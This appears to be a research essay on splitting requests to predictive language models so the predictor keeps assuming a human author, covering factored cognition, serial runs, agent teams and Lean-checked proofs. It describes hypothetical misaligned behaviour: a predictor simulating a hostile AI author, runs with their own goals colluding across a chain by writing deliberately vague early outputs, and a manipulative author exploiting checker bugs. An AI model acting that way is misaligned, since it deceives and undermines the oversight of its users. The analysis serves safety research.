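The editor should choose each piece so that a human could plausibly have written it, given its length, date, range of subjects and requested quality. A piece that fails on any one of these is evidence against a human author, even when the predictor is given none of the other pieces.

A request that covers many subjects should be split according to the training each subject requires. The chapter on heart surgery should get its own run, with a prompt that places it in a surgical textbook. Subjects that require similar training can share a run, so the editor could need only eight runs by keeping contract law with marine insurance and soil chemistry with volcanology.

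In the simplest version of the handbook calculation, a human had only a 0.05 chance of writing an expert chapter, because the same person had to write the whole book. But a surgeon almost certainly wrote any given chapter in a surgical textbook, and might match the AI's 0.5 chance. The likelihood ratio is then 1 instead of 10, so if the prior odds of an AI author are still 1 to 1,000, they don't change. At those odds, there is a 99% chance that humans wrote all ten of ten separate chapters. For chapters produced in a single run, the odds were 36 to 1 in favour of an AI even after allowing for polymaths, so the chance of a human author was less than 3%.

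This gain matters to an editor who wants the predictor to predict humans. For an editor who worries only about misaligned authors, a harmless AI also counts as a natural author. Current models can write expert chapters, so the natural probability of each piece may be close to 1. If so, with r at 0.001, a single run would be natural 99.9% of the time and all ten separate runs would be natural 99.0% of the time, so splitting would slightly increase the risk. With a chatbot, the author is an AI character however the editor splits the request, so splitting gains even less. Splitting is most valuable when a base model continues documents, or when the complete work would be beyond any AI that the predictor knows about.

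Quality is the easiest requirement to break by accident. If an editor asks for the best chapter on volcanology ever written, that run is implausible on its own, and splitting off the other nine chapters doesn't help. Length matters partly because, as the model writes, its own output adds to the evidence about who the author is. A flawless 15,000-word chapter by a specialist is believable enough, but 300,000 flawless words on volcanoes in a single run would gradually make a human author less credible.

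The predictor's probabilities are the ones that matter, and they may differ from the editor's. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a model that, without the user knowing, assigns an extremely low probability to a major nuclear war. If a user who considers war fairly likely sets it as a condition to keep AIs out of the predicted world, the request is far stranger than the user intended. They suggest first getting the model to state its probabilities, which should work for future events but is harder for invented versions of the present.

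A date may be too early for the surgeon to finish the chapter, or late enough for a dangerous AI to appear first. Suppose the chance that such an AI appears is 1% in the first year and 2% in the second, rising to 5% in the fifth. The chance that one appears during a single five-year run is 14%, while the chance that one appears in any of five separate runs, each covering only the first year, is 5%. If the chance were 1% every year, both totals would be 5%, so short runs reduce the risk only if the yearly chance rises.

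However, the short runs all cover the same year, and none can build on another's results. *Conditioning Generative Models with Restrictions*, a follow-up to the 2022 post about Alice, concludes that many short runs suit a broad problem, whose parts people can work on side by side. It suggests asking for the next five years of a research forum several times, with mild conditions that steer each run towards a different topic. For a deep problem, which needs one long sequence of discoveries, it looks for ways to make longer runs safer. One is to add the condition that the United States has banned the export of AI chip designs and so delayed the chips, though this makes the predicted world a little less likely in every run that uses it.

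The handbook is a broad problem. Nobody needs to finish the chapter on beekeeping before starting the one on coinage, so the editor can have all ten chapters within a day, though they will read as if ten people wrote them.

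## What happens when the pieces are joined

The editor now has ten chapters in ten voices, and two of the chapters give conflicting definitions of a warranty. The obvious remedy, pasting them all into one run and asking for a single consistent book, would put everything the editor carefully kept apart into one context window.

The damage depends on how the prompt attributes the chapters. If it attributes them all to one author, the odds are 36 to 1 in favour of an AI even after allowing for polymaths, the same as when one run wrote everything. If it attributes them to ten specialists, the different voices are to be expected, and edited collections are common. Using the invented numbers for teams, which assume half are well run, the odds in favour of an AI are then 1 to 50 at worst.

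The editing run also has to write, though, so its output adds to the evidence. If it rewrites chapter after chapter in the same voice and resolves every conflict correctly, the result multiplies the odds of an AI by 25, to about 1 to 2. The request still needs someone who knows ten fields, but as an editor rather than an author. A request for only uniform headings and spelling doesn't need such a person, so it barely changes the odds.

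A shared glossary can reintroduce the implausible whole before any chapter is written. If it has 300 entries from ten fields, all correct and in the same style, it exposes every run that receives it to the breadth of the full handbook. The editor can avoid this by giving each run only the entries its chapter uses. An outline that names one author for all ten subjects causes a similar problem, while one that lists ten contributors causes much less of one. House rules about length and spelling don't cause this problem.

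The harm from notes that software stores between runs depends on what they record. A note that a certain bridge is 412 metres long is almost no evidence of who is writing, but a log showing that the first four expert chapters took two hours is evidence of both breadth and speed.

### Feeding one run's output into the next

Some work can't be done in parallel because each step builds on the one before. It needs serial splitting, which means asking for the pieces one at a time and including earlier outputs in later requests.

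Take the ten-step plan again, in which each step has a natural probability of 0.3 and the prior odds of a manipulative AI are 0.001. If each prompt contains all the earlier results, run number k has to account for k steps at once. It is natural with probability

0.3ᵏ / (0.3ᵏ + 0.001)

| Run | Natural, if it sees no other results | Natural, if it sees all earlier results |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.7% | 99.7% |
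| 3 | 99.7% | 96.4% |
| 5 | 99.7% | 71% |
| 6 | 99.7% | 42% |
| 8 | 99.7% | 6% |
| 10 | 99.7% | 0.6% |

The tenth run is no safer than a single run for the whole plan. The first three runs are still fairly safe, so a user could join a few steps at a time.

This calculation ignores time, and including it makes the problem worse. Hubinger and colleagues argue that a result fed into a new run is even less likely than the original request, because a year's research now seems to have appeared overnight. If the chance of that happening naturally is one in a million, feeding in one result is enough to make a manipulative AI the best explanation. The user could date the second prompt a year later to give the research time to happen, but that moves the predicted world a year further into the future, when a dangerous AI is more likely to exist. For this reason, *Strategy For Conditioning Generative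 Models* lists how to string runs together safely as an open question.

The handbook mostly avoids the problem because its chapters don't build on one another and ten specialists can work at the same time. A prompt can therefore show the organ builder a surgeon's finished chapter without implying that anybody worked impossibly fast. The problem remains for research that needs one long chain of discoveries, because those steps can't be done at the same time.

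Hubinger and colleagues conclude that their objection effectively rules out most factored cognition. Ought's *Factored Cognition*, a project page from a research organisation that spent several years on the idea, defines this as solving hard problems by combining small contributions from people or models who mostly lack the wider context. Its example is a person who has 15 minutes to answer a question and 100 fast copies of themselves to help, each of whom also has 15 minutes. If every copy can call on 100 more, the second level has 10,000 assistants. Hubinger and colleagues object to the step in which each answer goes back up to whoever asked for it.

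Hubinger and colleagues add in a footnote that the improbability can't compound forever, because the model's best explanation will eventually be the correct one, that a predictive model like itself produced the research. Suppose the model assigns a prior probability of 1 in 1,000 to somebody having pasted in a predictor's output, and 1 in a million to a hostile superintelligence having written the text. If either would certainly produce the text, the first explanation stays 1,000 times as likely as the second, however improbable the text is from humans. Hubinger and colleagues still call the conclusion dangerous, since that predictor may not be aligned. A model that predicts another predictor also has to predict whose output that predictor was predicting, and they worry that such a chain could end in an AI with aims of its own.

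In 2023, AI authorship was mentioned only as an explanation for an extreme case. It is now the obvious explanation for a polished chapter in a prompt, and current models can often recognise AI prose from one text. Feeding outputs back into the prompt therefore weakens the hypothesis of a human author even more than the 2023 argument implies. It is also weaker evidence of a hostile author than that argument implies, as long as ordinary AIs could have written the text.

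In a chain of runs, a model with goals of its own could also choose early outputs that make later predictions easier, for instance by defining every term in the handbook so vaguely that no later chapter could contradict it. A model whose only goal is to get its current prediction right would normally have no reason to do this. Hubinger and colleagues think it might if it could not tell which run in the chain it was, or if it would cooperate with the other runs.

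Training a model on the combined output can bring the whole back permanently, because it changes the internal numbers behind every later run. A prompt affects only one run, and the editor can always start a clean one. Some versions of factored cognition train on combined output deliberately. In imitative amplification, a person answers a hard question by dividing it among copies of a model, and developers then train the next model to give the combined answer directly. They repeat the process, hoping to get steadily more capable models.

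The next model has then learned from text written by AIs, which makes it more likely to predict an AI. It may also end up predicting itself. Several different predictions could then each come true if someone acts on them, as a forecast of falling share prices can cause a fall by making people sell. Hubinger and colleagues are pessimistic about the method but don't dismiss it. If the model only predicts what the procedure would have produced anyway, training should reach the same result faster. But if one model in the series predicts a hostile AI, later models that predict the outcome will predict that AI too.

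Developers could also train on the handbook by accident, if the editor publishes it online.

### Starting each day with yesterday's notes

There is an ingenious reply to the objection about serial work. Instead of predicting a researcher's output years ahead, the predictor predicts one day in the present. The researcher then wakes up again on the same morning, with no memory of that day but with a written record of all the work so far. A thousand restarts yield nearly three years of research in which each day builds on the last. (In practice the date would drift forward with the real calendar while the runs took place.)

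Daily restarts could reduce the risk considerably. With the invented figures used earlier, a single five-year run has a 14% chance of encountering a dangerous AI. Restarting every day for five years would keep the risk at the first year's rate and lower that chance to about 5%, no higher than for five parallel one-year runs.

However, this only deals with AIs that might appear later. Each morning the predictor still has to explain expert notes that the researcher doesn't remember writing. Illness or a prank might explain one day's notes, but hardly three years' worth. If each further day of notes makes a natural cause ten times less likely, and the prior odds of a hostile superintelligence are one in a million, the two explanations are equally likely after six restarts.

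The user could avoid this by truthfully stating in the prompt that the researcher has joined a project in which a predictor supplies the notes. The notes are then unsurprising, and a human is still the likely author of the next entry. This deliberately accepts the conclusion in the footnote, so the predicted world now contains a predictor that may or may not be aligned. The prompt would be more convincing if the project were real. A real researcher could occasionally work from the notes, and the user could compare the result with the model's prediction. Each check takes a day of the researcher's time and covers only that day.

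*Solving math problems by relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, describes an experiment in late 2018 in which 103 volunteer programmers each spent ten minutes on a mathematical programming problem, then passed their notes and code to someone who had never seen the problem. They spent 48 hours in total on 40 problems, an average of 72 minutes each, and solved four. One of these programmers working alone would have needed between 20 and 90 minutes per problem.

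The organisers don't think the result shows much, because the players were new to the method and spread thinly over the problems. The failures are more informative. One player sometimes opened a ten-page document with no clear next step and spent the whole ten minutes reading. That player made the most progress when the notes named a small task that needed no knowledge of the whole problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. In the longest chain, which had 41 players, a one-line bug survived to the end because nobody could find it in ten minutes.

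Notes of that kind would also suit the restarting researcher. Three years of daily records would be too long to read in a morning, so somebody has to condense them. A page that says only "write a fast test for prime numbers" shows very little evidence of the three years of brilliant work behind it. But with such a short page, the researcher is also unlikely to notice that an earlier day's work was wrong.

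### Contradictions between chapters

A run without access to the other chapters can make its own chapter expert, readable and the right length, but it can't ensure consistency, which depends on what the other chapters contain. If one run gives a bridge a span of 410 metres and another gives it 412, neither chapter looks wrong on its own. To prevent the conflict, someone has to compare the figures or both runs have to take the figure from the same source.

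A human editor can compare the chapters, so that no prompt contains more than one. But reading the handbook's 150,000 words once takes twelve and a half hours at 200 words a minute, and the editor would need to know ten subjects to settle the conflicts. The editor can send a single doubtful paragraph to a fresh run that presents it as part of a specialist textbook, which reveals little about the handbook.

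Alternatively, each run can compare two chapters. If the prompts credit both to one author, the odds that the author is an AI are 1 to 10 using the simplest numbers, far lower than in a run given all ten chapters. Nine runs can compare each chapter with the next, but that leaves 36 of the 45 pairs unchecked. If contract law is chapter 1 and marine insurance is chapter 7, no run would include both meanings of "warranty".

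The editor could also decide which details the chapters will share before anybody writes them. A sheet might give the span of the bridge, the units of measurement, and the meaning of "warranty" in each branch of law, with each run receiving only the lines it needs. This prevents only the conflicts that the editor foresees. The chapters on volcanology and soil chemistry may still give different dates for the same eruption if the editor didn't expect both to mention it. Changing a line halfway through also means rewriting every chapter that used it.

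| Who compares the chapters | What a model run sees | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One editing run | All ten chapters | 200,000 tokens of reading, and the whole returns |
| A human editor | One chapter | At least 12.5 hours, and knowledge of ten fields |
| Runs on neighbouring chapters | Two chapters | 360,000 tokens, with 36 pairs unchecked |
| Runs on every pair | Two chapters | 1.8 million tokens |
| Nobody, with interfaces fixed in advance | One chapter and a few shared lines | Planning, and rewriting if the plan changes |

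*Costs for ten chapters of about 20,000 tokens each.*

Measurements on teams of AI agents suggest that joining work often takes more computation than dividing it. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared teams with a single agent at matched performance. Compared with the single agent, teams whose agents worked independently used 58% more tokens, teams with a coordinator used 285% more, teams whose agents talked directly to each other used 263% more, and teams that did both used 515% more. The tasks didn't involve writing handbooks, and the paper found that the overhead hurt most where agents had to use many tools.

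The extra tokens can reduce mistakes. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) models a team whose combined output fails if any piece contains an undetected error. With ten workers who each make an error 5% of the time, the combined output fails 40% of the time. A reviewer who catches three-quarters of the errors when the pieces are joined cuts that to 12%. The paper cites measurements in which the error rate was 17.2 times a single agent's for independent agents and 4.4 times for centrally coordinated ones. In this model, that difference would correspond to a coordinator who catches about three-quarters of the errors.

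Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, had teams of 1 to 32 agents build web applications such as a shop and a library system. Token use per agent fell as teams grew to about eight agents, then rose. They call eight the efficient size, but total token use rose with every increase in team size, so smaller teams used fewer tokens to build an application.

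They also designed a team around a coordinator, which assigns tasks, forwards the results that other agents need and assembles the final product. Ten specialists need ten links to the coordinator instead of 45 to each other. The team was similar to other systems in quality and token use, but slower. For the handbook, the specialists' prompts would stay narrow, and the coordinator's prompt would cover the whole book. If the coordinator is a model, the instructions it gives come from an author who can supervise ten professions, and every chapter depends on those instructions.

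### Whether small pieces add up

Even if the editor can join the pieces safely, isolated runs may not be able to do the work. Ought (2020) tested whether people can judge an argument when each person sees only one step. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert, made a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, and supported it with smaller claims and short quotations. A second expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw one step, and the claim passed only if every step passed.

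Judges assessed 49 claims, about half of them true. Their accuracy was 55% when they saw only the claim, 65% with one level of supporting quotations and 69% with two. Ought chose the cut-offs after seeing the results, and other settings brought accuracy down to 55%.

Some of the failures occurred because no short quotation contained the necessary evidence. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. The words "kids" and "brats" in the quotations seemed to fit, and only remarks scattered through the review showed that the characters were older. In another review, a whole paragraph showed that the critic liked the film, though no single sentence did. For much the same reason, the text in a volcanology run doesn't show that its chapter belongs to an implausible book. Splitting a text hides evidence spread across it, whether or not the user wants it hidden.

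Splitting a very long task into small pieces has worked at least once. When Meyerson and colleagues gave each move of the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi its own run, the system made more than a million moves without an error. Leading models that attempt the whole puzzle in a single run usually succeed with up to five or six disks, which take 31 or 63 moves, and almost always fail with more.

The system succeeded partly by discarding long or badly formatted answers and asking again. The error rate rose from roughly 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 when an answer went past about 700 tokens. Discarding an answer wastes little work when each run makes only one move. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the cost of a reliable solution then grows only slightly faster than the total number of moves, but that it grows exponentially with the number of moves per run.

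Although this task was split serially, it largely avoids the objection about authors. The prompt for move 500,000 contains the strategy, the last move and the position of the disks. A child could have set up that position by hand, so it isn't evidence that 499,999 perfect moves came before it. Feeding outputs back therefore makes the whole implausible again only if the outputs contain evidence of how they were produced. A chapter or a year of research notes contains a great deal of that evidence, but a puzzle position contains almost none.

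The puzzle also suits this method unusually well. The researchers supplied a working strategy and decided in advance what counted as one step, so the runs only had to carry it out. They acknowledge this and treat finding good ways to divide a task as a separate open problem. Finding the strategy is often most of the work in research.

Large teams can now find strategies too, but their members don't work in isolation. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, a group of 10,000 AI agents at OpenAI found a singularity in the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The programmer Simon Willison quotes OpenAI's account that the agents took about 88 hours, sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens of output. That averages 270 messages and 13 million tokens per agent, or 65 handbooks each. Axios' *OpenAI's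 historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the work cost millions of dollars.

Ten thousand agents form about 50 million pairs, and if each message went to one recipient, at least 94% of those pairs never exchanged one. Still, the agents read each other's results for 88 hours, which is exactly what Hubinger and colleagues warned against. No agent could sensibly have concluded that a human was writing. The result is strong evidence that many runs can together produce a great discovery, but it doesn't support the hope that small, separate pieces that each look human could produce one.

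### Proofs that a machine can check

Authorship also matters much less for the agents' proof than for any other kind of output, because OpenAI translated it into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, where a manipulative author gains nothing from being persuasive.

Machine checking also makes joining easier. Once people have fixed the definitions and the statement of each intermediate result, separate runs can prove separate results. Lean checks each proof against the agreed statements, so ten pieces need ten checks instead of 45 pairwise comparisons. If a proof relies on something that the plan left out, Lean rejects it, whereas an editor might not notice the same gap in a chapter.

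In 2023, Hubinger and colleagues considered accepting outputs from a possibly hostile author as long as the outputs were machine-readable proofs. They thought this was unlikely to work because people knew how to verify almost none of the outputs they would want from a powerful AI, and the verification itself would probably have weaknesses, especially if a human ever saw the output.

In mathematics, doubt about what people can verify is now much less warranted. Translating the Navier–Stokes proof into Lean and checking it took 17 hours, about a fifth of the time it took to find the proof. Axiom's Lean translation of the classification of finite simple groups took 24 days. For results like these, a user can reasonably demand a checked proof.

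Proof checking would help with very little of the handbook. A checker could confirm that a bridge cable of a given thickness will carry a given load with a given safety margin. But an author who wanted the bridge to fail could put the error in the wind speed used to calculate the load, and the checker would still accept the proof. A checker couldn't verify a chapter on beekeeping, because good beekeeping advice has no formal definition.

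Even in pure mathematics, someone has to check that the formal statement means what readers think it means. A correct proof may establish something weaker than its title suggests if one definition excludes a difficult case. Reading the statement and its definitions is much less work than reading the proof, but it takes a specialist, and Lean can't do it.

The doubt about human readers has changed the least. Someone who only wants to know whether a theorem is true can run the checker without reading the proof, and sees only a yes or no. An author could still exploit a bug in the checker, though a second, independently written checker would make that harder. But people usually want to understand a proof, and no checker has approved the English explanation they would read. A full solution to the alignment problem, the output that Hubinger and colleagues had most in mind, would be of little use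 until somebody read it.
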